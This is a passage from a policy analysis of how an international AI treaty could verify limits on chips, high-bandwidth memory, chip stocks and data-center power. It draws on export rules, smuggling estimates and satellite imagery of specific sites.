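On April 9 of the same month, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export to China the H20 and any other chip matching its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to a filing by Nvidia (2025). Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other devices. TrendForce (2025) reported that Intel gave its Chinese customers more specific thresholds of 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory, 1,100 for input and output, or 1,700 for the two together. The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the first threshold. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and purchase commitments. By late July, however, the government was signaling that it might allow sales again, according to Fortune (2025).

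In January 2026, the bureau combined speed and memory in one rule. It agreed to consider exports to China case by case for chips that stay below both of these limits:

| | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | under 21,000 | under 6,500 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 GB/s |

DRAM is the standard working memory in computers, and HBM is one form of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security also counts DRAM outside the chip's package. Any bandwidth that the declaration leaves out of the interconnect figure has to appear in the memory figure, so a designer can't lower the total by routing memory through another connection.

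A chip fails if it exceeds either limit, so an H20 with twice the memory bandwidth would fail despite its slow arithmetic. But an H20 with a memory bandwidth of 6,400 gigabytes per second would pass, and would count as 1.9 H100s by that measure.

The rule restricts how many chips a country can buy through a separate ceiling of 50 percent of US sales. IAPS estimates that this ceiling allows China up to 900,000 H200-equivalents. If all of them were H200s, their combined memory bandwidth would equal that of about 1.3 million H100s.

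How far the policy has loosened also depends on whether one measures speed or memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out that the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power but only 20 percent more memory bandwidth. The looser policy therefore helps Chinese companies much more with pre-training than with generating text. But the first H200s arrived only in August, and most of each buyer's allowance of up to 100,000 has to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

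The most useful part of the rule for a treaty may be its requirement that applicants declare a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power. Inspectors could calculate several totals from the same declaration. The required laboratory test covers all of these figures except peak power.

### A memory ceiling for unregistered clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to risky development of superhuman AI, has proposed a treaty that would require owners to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. In April 2026, it added a second trigger for registration, 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the aim was to stop evaders from training a model across many small unregistered clusters.

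The new trigger changes the largest unregistered cluster considerably for some chips:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips allowed by speed | Chips allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 107 | 13 |
| MI325X | 256 GB | 12 | 5 |

With the speed test alone, an evader could put 107 H20s in one place without registering them. Together they would have about 10,300 gigabytes of memory and eight times the bandwidth of 16 H100s. The memory test lowers the limit to 13 H20s, whose total bandwidth is slightly below that of 16 H100s. MIRI's memory ceiling applies only to capacity, but for these chips it also restricts bandwidth, because each HBM stack adds both.

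Capacity matters in training because the cluster has to hold more than the parameters. Common methods keep about 16 bytes per parameter, including the latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. At that rate, 1,280 gigabytes is enough to train a model of about 80 billion parameters, before allowing for other working data. The 107 H20s could hold a model of about 640 billion parameters.

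MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and requires five times as many separate sites. The exact factors are uncertain because the estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, but the chip counts make it clear that both would rise. The drawback is that more ordinary equipment needs registration. A single server with eight MI325Xs has 2,048 gigabytes of memory and would exceed the ceiling, even though its speed is only 10.6 H100-equivalents.

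An evader could also keep some of the training data in the server's ordinary memory, which MIRI's definition doesn't count. Zhong and colleagues describe systems that already do this with data that isn't needed at the moment. Ordinary memory is far slower, so using it for extra capacity would make training take longer.

### Counting memory at the factory

HBM could also give inspectors a separate check on the number of AI chips. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make 97 percent of HBM wafers, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Every major AI chipmaker uses HBM, which makes up about half of a chip's production cost. Factories make the stacks separately before joining them to the processor, so an inspector can count them in between.

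An H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If a country declares 100,000 new H100s but has bought 800,000 stacks of the right type, 300,000 are unaccounted for, enough for another 60,000 chips. Some will be spares or defective parts, and the owner would have to show them. US export law already requires similar bookkeeping on a small scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets American and allied companies send HBM to their own packaging plants in restricted countries if its bandwidth density is below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. The companies have to track what they send and what comes back, and resolve or report any discrepancy.

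Stacks are a poor unit for a lasting limit because they keep improving. In Ma and Patterson's comparison of HBM generations, a stack of the type introduced in 2022 holds up to 24 gigabytes and moves 819 gigabytes per second, while the 2026 type holds up to 64 gigabytes and moves 2,048 gigabytes per second. A quota of one million stacks would therefore allow 2.5 times as much bandwidth in 2026 as in 2022, which a quota set in gigabytes per second would prevent.

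A stack is also easy to confuse with the memory dies inside it. AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese manufacturers can make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 chips comparable to the H100, assuming eight stacks per chip and a 70 percent yield. The calculation works only if the 7 million are complete stacks. If they were single dies, with eight to a stack, they would supply about 77,000 chips.

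Chinese production is the main threat to this approach over time. CXMT, the country's leading DRAM maker, produces a generation of HBM that South Korean companies first made in 2016, and it is developing a newer one that would put it three to four years behind them. Inspections limited to the three established producers would miss a growing share of supply, so China would have to open its factories to inspection as well.

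Limits on HBM sales also miss memory that has already been bought. The US government signaled its HBM control about nine months in advance. Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung in that time, and Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the last month before the control took effect. AI Frontiers estimates that these stacks were enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. A treaty would need to make parties declare their existing stocks, and every party would have time to build them up during negotiations.

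After the control took effect, several Taiwanese companies reportedly used its exemption for finished chips. They attached Samsung's HBM loosely to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could remove it and use it in AI chips. SemiAnalysis believes this trade has stopped. Counting memory at the factory would have caught it, because the count doesn't depend on what the memory is later attached to.

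### Other memory and divided work

A limit on HBM gives designers a reason to use other memory. The simplest substitute is ordinary low-power memory, the kind in phones, but it is unattractive. By Ma and Patterson's figures, a designer would need 32 modules to match the bandwidth of one current HBM stack, and together they would use 96 watts, compared with the stack's 40. The US bandwidth test would still count the modules because they are DRAM.

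High-bandwidth flash is a more serious alternative. It stacks the kind of memory found in solid-state drives, and Ma and Patterson expect one stack to hold 512 gigabytes and read as fast as HBM. The January 2026 rule counts only DRAM and would leave out flash. Because flash wears out with repeated writing, it suits a finished model, whose parameters no longer change, but works poorly for training, which rewrites parameters thousands of times. Designers could therefore use it to get around a memory limit on running models more easily than one on training them.

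Some chips, such as those built by the US companies Cerebras and Groq, keep the model in SRAM, which is very fast memory on the processor itself. A limit on HBM or DRAM would not cover this memory, though the chips' arithmetic would still count toward a limit on speed. According to Ma and Patterson, language models soon outgrew the SRAM, and both companies had to add external DRAM. An owner can still spread a model over many such chips, so a treaty should count all memory that can hold parameters, including SRAM.

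Owners can also divide the work among specialized chips. In reinforcement learning, they can already train on one kind of chip and generate attempts on another, and they can split the generation further. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes assigning long attempts to chips with high bandwidth and large batches of shorter ones to cheaper chips with less bandwidth. If a treaty covered only chips that exceeded both a speed limit and a bandwidth limit, an owner could train on fast chips below the bandwidth limit, generate attempts on high-bandwidth chips below the speed limit, and declare neither.

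Separate ceilings on a fleet's total speed and total bandwidth would prevent that, because every chip would add to both totals. Specialization would still let an owner waste less of each allowance. The 1.33-fold saving that Zhong and colleagues achieved gives a rough idea of how much the owner might gain.

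## Capping the stock of AI chips

A ceiling on the stock of chips limits how much computing power a country or company may hold. If a treaty set the ceiling at one million H100-equivalents, inspectors would need to know which chips the party held on the first day and every chip it gained or lost afterward. Nuclear inspectors keep the same kind of account for uranium and plutonium. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track chip production, but only two would cap production.

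### The opening declaration and the running balance

Each party first declares its chips by model, serial number and location. Inspectors then visit the data centers and count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors also install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. The paper favors tracking chips, which come from a few factories, over searching for secret data centers, because covert sites may be hard to find and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

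After the first count, a simple balance gives the stock that each party should have:

**closing stock = opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported − chips destroyed**

Suppose a country declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. During the year it acquires 300,000, exports 50,000 and destroys 100,000, so it should end with 1,150,000. If inspectors find only 1,110,000, 40,000 are missing. Those chips could repeat the 90-day training run of the 10,000-chip reference cluster in a little over three weeks.

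The same sum works for the whole world. The total number of chips declared should equal the number made minus the number destroyed. A shortfall would show that someone was hiding chips, though not who.

Chips in transit are harder to account for. Epoch AI notes that chips can take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation, and that Nvidia alone held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked* reports figures showing that the five largest designers of AI chips shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of that year. If each chip takes a month to get from the factory to a working data center, about 1.5 million are on the way at any time. A cheater could easily hide 40,000 among them if inspectors compared only totals, so the registry has to track individual chips.

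Scrapping needs equal care because, under a ceiling, every destroyed chip makes room for a new one. This gives owners a reason to report old chips as destroyed and keep using them. Public records are little help. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, partly because experts disagree about how long chips last. For the cloud company CoreWeave, Epoch AI assumed that about half of the 17,000 chips it had in 2022 were retired in 2023. Inspectors would have to watch the destruction and match the serial numbers themselves.

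### From the factory to the data center

New chips are the easiest part of the stock to register. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors and dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow each chip from TSMC through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data center. They would require any factory that inspectors could not track to stop production. They consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex.

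Customs records already give outsiders a partial view of this flow. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including what China makes itself. The estimate is possible because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as Yam News (2026) explains.

Counting chips at the factory shows how many exist, but the buyer may be a front for someone else. Huawei reportedly had its Ascend 910C made illicitly at a TSMC factory, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*. The registry therefore has to identify the final owner and confirm that the chips reached that owner.

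### China's own production

Records from TSMC will cover less of the world's supply as China builds up its own. Estimates of Chinese output vary. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites an average of several forecasts, compiled by the Center for a New American Security, that puts Huawei's 2026 output at 390,000 H200-equivalents (the same number of H100-equivalents). The Institute for Progress estimates that one million exported chips, mostly H200s, would be about four times what China can make this year, which implies roughly 250,000. Both figures may be low, since Voronoi lists Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 as 132,000 H100-equivalents, a rate of 528,000 a year.

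All of these figures are small compared with American output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Using deliberately generous assumptions, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its output as a share of Nvidia's would fall from 4 to 2 percent, because Nvidia is growing faster.

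An inspector, though, should compare China's production with the shortfall in the example above, not with Nvidia's sales. If China made 390,000 H100-equivalents in a year and inspectors missed a tenth, the hidden 39,000 would nearly equal that shortfall. A ceiling would also stop the American growth that keeps China's share so low.

China's position later in the decade is much less certain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that, under strict export controls, the computing power installed in the United States in 2030 would be 17 times the total available to Chinese firms if Chinese production grew slowly, and 5 times if it grew quickly. A treaty meant to last until then would need inspectors in Chinese factories from the start, while there are still few factories to inspect.

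### How much of the existing stock has a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate that the world has 20.2 million leading AI chips. Of these, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

The units the paper calls chips are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, so the total is about 20 million. It also puts Chinese customers' share at just over 5 percent, which matches 1.12 million out of 20.2 million. The number of physical chips is different. CoreWeave's fleet, for example, had about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025 but counted as 852,000 H100-equivalents.

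These figures stop at the end of 2025 and are already far out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Shipments in the last quarter of 2025 were 4.5 million H100-equivalents. At that pace of growth, about 22 million more would have shipped by the end of September 2026, bringing the total to roughly 42 million. If 78 percent still had a known owner, as in 2025, more than 9 million would have no known owner.

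Even the traced part of the stock is estimated from indirect evidence. Nvidia discloses that about half of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers, financial analysts estimate how much each one bought, and Epoch AI checks the result against the companies' capital spending. For most of Epoch AI's sales estimates, the top of the likely range is about twice the bottom. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't establish where they are, and Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the stock.

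However, most of the untraced chips are probably not hidden. Many belong to dozens of smaller cloud companies, national AI projects or firms such as Tesla, which has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. A government that could demand sales records would soon identify many of these owners. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

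Chips made before the agreement are therefore the hardest to account for. If the registry catches every new chip, inspectors have to search for hidden ones only once, at the start, but any they miss will stay uncounted. In an open market, a hidden stock quickly loses importance because the world's total grows so fast; it tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Under a ceiling, a hidden stock would keep its relative value until the chips wore out. Parties could also stockpile chips during negotiations, just as they could stockpile memory.

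### Smuggled chips

Smuggling into China shows how chips can disappear after they leave the factory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's, and corresponds to 466,000 physical chips.

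Epoch AI combined two calculations. The first starts from public allegations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of that total. In one, US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centers. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. To allow for undetected cases, Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

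The second estimate, 700,000, came from multiplying the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The two results agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about unobserved trade. The true total is not far above the number alleged if investigators discover 80 percent of smuggling, but several times higher if they discover 10 percent.

More recent evidence points to a higher total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. CoreWeave's H100s use about 1.47 kilowatts each, including their share of the other computing equipment. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run about one million H100s. If the chips were all B200s, which do more computing per watt, they would match the computing power of about 1.8 million H100s. Chips that arrived in 2026 may account for part of the difference from Epoch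 AI's estimate.

Customs records offer a cruder version of the running balance. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported exports to China. Much of the gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it goes first. A server shipped through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues calculate an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 for shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia, which suggests AI servers. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found a similar mismatch between Malaysia and China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

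Smuggling also distorts the ownership figures. Epoch AI assumes that the largest cloud companies received the chips attributed to them and that smugglers mostly used server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies. If so, about a fifth of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the mixed category are in China.

A treaty could make the buyer and seller report the same serial numbers for every shipment, and inspectors could return to check that the chips had not been moved. Chips could also report their own location. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) says this idea is gaining support among US policymakers. A server at a known place sends a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. Scher and Thiergart warn that an owner who extracted the key could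 make another device answer in the chip's place. Most existing chips would also need a new or additional component for the method to be secure.

### Rented chips, gaming cards and upgrades

A cap could apply to a chip's owner, its user or the country where it is installed, and the owner and user may be different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their chips, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes to the cloud companies. A cap on the chips each company owns would hardly affect the two developers directly, although it could limit how many chips their suppliers had to rent out.

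A national ceiling that counts only chips inside the country has a similar gap, because companies can rent chips abroad. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A US rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals, but a treaty would still have to specify which country's allowance a rented chip counts against. It could count the chip against both the host country and the tenant's country, which would close the gap but count some chips twice.

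Gaming graphics cards are a smaller source of computing power but much harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out, and Epoch AI counts only chips made for AI. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285, a third of the H100's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, 2025) would allow up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, or about 48 of these cards. Gaming cards have less memory and slower connections than AI chips, so they are inconvenient for training large models. A treaty could reasonably leave individual buyers alone and require sellers to report bulk orders.

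Upgrades matter most if the ceiling counts chips instead of computing power. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of their computing power, according to Yam News, so it could gain a lot of computing power by replacing its chips one for one with faster ones. New models can quickly raise the computing power of a given number of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's AI chips by its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65 percent in number but doubled in computing power, so the average chip shipped was about a fifth faster than three months earlier.

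A cap measured in H100-equivalents prevents this, but it doesn't count improvements in memory or in the connections between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### The 50 percent condition

The US rule of January 2026 on chip exports to China contains a working example of a quantity limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider an export license only if this condition holds for the product:

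**total TPP shipped to China and Macau ≤ 50% of total TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States**

The US total covers the period from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the license application. If US customers have received 1.8 million H200s, China may receive up to 900,000. Every H200 has the same TPP, so the limit effectively caps the number of chips.

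The total is cumulative, so it never falls. When the rule took effect, China's allowance already reflected all earlier US purchases of the H200, and it doesn't shrink if American companies scrap those chips.

Counting each product separately is stricter than limiting the total, since a buyer can't use an unfilled allowance for AMD's MI325X to get more H200s. It also removes much of the reason to design a special chip for China, as Nvidia did with the H20, because a chip with no US customers has an allowance of zero. The rule covers only older and slower products, while American buyers can also get newer ones, so the limit keeps China's total from these sales far below half of the American total.

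The limit is still high compared with what China has. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that exports at the maximum would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected level for 2026. Globally, 900,000 H100-equivalents was about 18 days of sales at the end of 2025.

So far, Beijing has held back imports more than the 50 percent condition has. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November because China had not approved large-scale imports. A treaty registry would need a category for such chips, which have left the seller but are not yet in use.

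The condition is seriously limited as a model for a treaty because it restricts China only in relation to the United States. Both countries could keep adding chips as long as the ratio held. It also ignores chips that China makes, smuggles or rents. A ratio could preserve a lead or an agreed balance, but slowing AI development would also require a fixed ceiling.

### What a ceiling would restrict

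To verify a ceiling on chips, inspectors have to see the hardware but don't need to know what it is computing, so a developer can't evade the limit by lying about what it is running. The ceiling also covers every use that needs chips, including experiments and large numbers of AI agents.

A cap on the stock of AI chips also restricts services that nobody is worried about, because it counts chips regardless of their use. Google uses its chips to train its Gemini models, rent computing power to other companies, answer searches and choose advertisements. Epoch AI can't tell which kind of use is largest at the big cloud companies, but it concludes that the leading AI developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power. Even if a treaty froze the stock, companies could move chips from ordinary services to training and build larger models than before.

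The size of existing fleets makes this a practical problem. Google's fleet of 5 million H100-equivalents is 500 times the size of the reference cluster. Running together for 90 days at the same utilization, these chips could in principle perform about 1.5 × 10^28 operations, 150 times the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. A ceiling that kept Google from exceeding that threshold in 90 days would have to limit it to about 32,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of its fleet. Even then, Google could pass the threshold by training for longer.

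A freeze at current levels would do much more to slow growth. It would end the rapid increase in computing power available for research and for running AI agents, without requiring a definition of a dangerous training run. But it would also preserve the present distribution, in which the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. China would have little reason to accept that. Equal ceilings at China's current level would require the United States to dismantle or export about 86 percent of its stock, while ceilings at the American level would let China expand sevenfold.

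## Capping data-center power

Chips need electricity to run, and tens of thousands of them use as much as a small city. A treaty could therefore cap the electric power of data centers instead of the number of chips. Inspectors would not have to follow each chip from the factory to its owner, and much of the equipment they would look for, such as substations, generators and cooling units, is outdoors.

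### Which megawatts to cap

The figure in "100-megawatt data center" can refer to several quantities. The grid connection is the most power the utility has agreed to deliver. Installed generation is the capacity of the turbines and backup generators at the site. IT power is the most power the computing equipment can use. Actual draw is the power the whole site uses at a given moment or on average.

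Data centers' IT power, total capacity and average draw differ widely. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts). With cooling and other overhead, they can use 20.4 GW. Their average draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of that capacity, or about 12 to 16 GW, because some equipment is always idle or under repair.

A cap on grid connections would be the easiest to check, since utilities keep records of them, but it would miss power that the owner generates. The plan for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on gas turbines at the site and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Adding the capacity of a site's generators to its grid connection would count some power twice. Most sites have diesel generators that run only when the main supply fails, so a site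 with a 100-megawatt connection and 100 megawatts of diesel backup never uses 200 megawatts.

A cap on average draw would require meter readings and leave room for a quick breakout. If an owner's equipment runs at 70 percent of capacity on average, a cap of 100 megawatts on average draw allows 143 megawatts of equipment. The owner could then exceed the cap by 43 percent by running all of it at full capacity.

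IT power is the best basis for a limit because it tracks the number of chips most closely. But outsiders can't read it from a meter at the fence, so they have to infer it from what they can see.

### From the chip to the building

An H100 uses 0.7 kilowatts by itself and 1.275 with its share of the server. Epoch AI adds another 14 percent for computing equipment outside the AI servers, such as network switches:

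**IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14**

For the cooling overhead, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at sites run by the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better evidence.

| Where the cap applies | Kilowatts per H100 | H100s allowed by 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 0.70 | 143,000 |
| AI servers | 1.28 | 78,000 |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | 1.45 | 69,000 |
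| Whole site, overhead of 1.2 | 1.74 | 57,000 |
| Whole site, overhead of 1.4 | 2.03 | 49,000 |

The same cap in megawatts can allow almost three times as many chips at one measurement point as at another. The reference cluster of 10,000 H100s has a server power of 10 to 13 megawatts, an IT power of about 14.5 megawatts once the network is included, and a facility power of 17 to 20 megawatts.

A cap on the whole site also rewards efficient cooling. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, found an average overhead of 1.44 at data centers of 30 megawatts or more, while Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. An owner who cut overhead from 1.44 to 1.09 could run about a third more computing equipment on the same electricity.

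### Estimating power from outside

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A current Nvidia rack uses more than 100 kilowatts on about half a square meter of floor, ten times as much as a typical rack in an ordinary data center. Fans inside the building can't remove that much heat, so liquid carries it to large outdoor cooling units that satellites can photograph.

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company statements or permits, and then looks for it in satellite images. It checks for rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish AI data centers from warehouses and factories. It then counts the cooling units and uses each unit's type, size, and number and diameter of fans to estimate how much heat it can remove. It bases these estimates on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

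**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ allowance for other heat**

The allowance is needed because power supplies and lighting give off heat too.

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. The match confirms the cooling estimate but not the estimate of the building's power based on it. Epoch AI now lists each completed building at its Omaha site with only 79 megawatts of IT power, so either the towers have a lot of spare capacity or Epoch AI gave other evidence more weight.

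Epoch AI's cooling model gave between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures available for comparison. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model partly to fit those figures, so errors at new sites are probably larger. Overall, it estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

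An error factor of 1.4 is acceptable for industry statistics but awkward for a treaty. If outsiders estimate a country's sites at 1 GW of IT power, the true figure could well be 1.4 GW, and the extra 400 MW would run about 275,000 H100s. Errors at different sites partly cancel out, but a mistake about a cooling design that the country uses everywhere would not.

Additional sources narrow the range. Data centers in the United States normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, which list the number and size of the generators. Owners often install enough backup for the whole site, although this is becoming less common at the largest sites. For the Abilene data center, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. Permits are much harder to find in some countries, and a government that wanted to hide a site would not publish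 them.

Epoch AI's database now covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Its known gaps include the many sites under 100 megawatts and Amazon's standard cloud data centers, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling units outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as racks use more power.

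### Satellite images of Ajman and Memphis

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, compares satellite images with public statements at two sites. One is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still incomplete in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved the completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

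A country breaking a treaty would understate its progress, whereas Khazna had exaggerated, but the same kind of satellite images would reveal either. The images were also cheap, and some came from a free European service with a resolution of ten meters.

FAS examined Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built with 200,000 AI chips. The local utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third looked about as large as the second, so FAS inferred another 150, for a total of 308. The utility's figures were 8, 142 and 150 megawatts, for a total of 300. The utility had announced its total months before the satellite took the image, so this was not a blind test. The estimate from cooling equipment was much less precise, at 200 to 500 megawatts.

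Counting turbines worked better than estimating megawatts. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs taken by April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones. It received permission for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12. A treaty could have each owner declare the number and type of turbines, substations and cooling units at a site, so that inspectors could count equipment instead of calculating power.

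Both sites were already publicly known. FAS considers satellite images useful for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centers or tracking what happens in them once they are running.

### How small a site outsiders can find

Searching for unknown sites gets harder as they get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the signs that a data center would show at three sizes, assuming that nobody is trying to hide it:

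| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Little else of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-meter shipping container |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square meters. Cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under roughly 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only the kind of chillers that many commercial buildings have.

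The best evidence for a boundary near 10 megawatts comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. With only four smaller sites, and none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the test can't establish exactly where detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

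Utility records offer a separate check, because a data center's electricity use is high and nearly constant, while most buildings use less at night. But many other customers have the same pattern, including aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of about 10.3 gigawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. The pattern also doesn't distinguish AI sites from other data centers. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000.

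The two methods work best together, because a data center that looks like a warehouse may still have a suspicious electricity bill, and a site without a grid connection may have visible cooling towers. But utility records are available only if the utility cooperates, and a government hiding a site could prevent that.

Ten megawatts is a useful detection threshold for a treaty aimed at large clusters, since the reference cluster draws close to that much power. It is far too high to detect clusters at MIRI's proposed registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, which need about 23 kilowatts. An owner could also avoid detection by spreading one training run over many small sites, though the slower connections between them would make training less efficient.

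### Private power and hidden cooling

An owner who wanted to hide a large site would need to conceal both its electricity supply and its heat. Private generation would keep the site's power use out of utility records. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for the roughly 130 megawatts that servers with 100,000 H100s draw. A state with such reactors could power a secret site without using the grid. Gas turbines are easier to obtain but also easier to see, and xAI's were noticed. Koopmanschap and Barten add that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power could make off-grid sites look normal.

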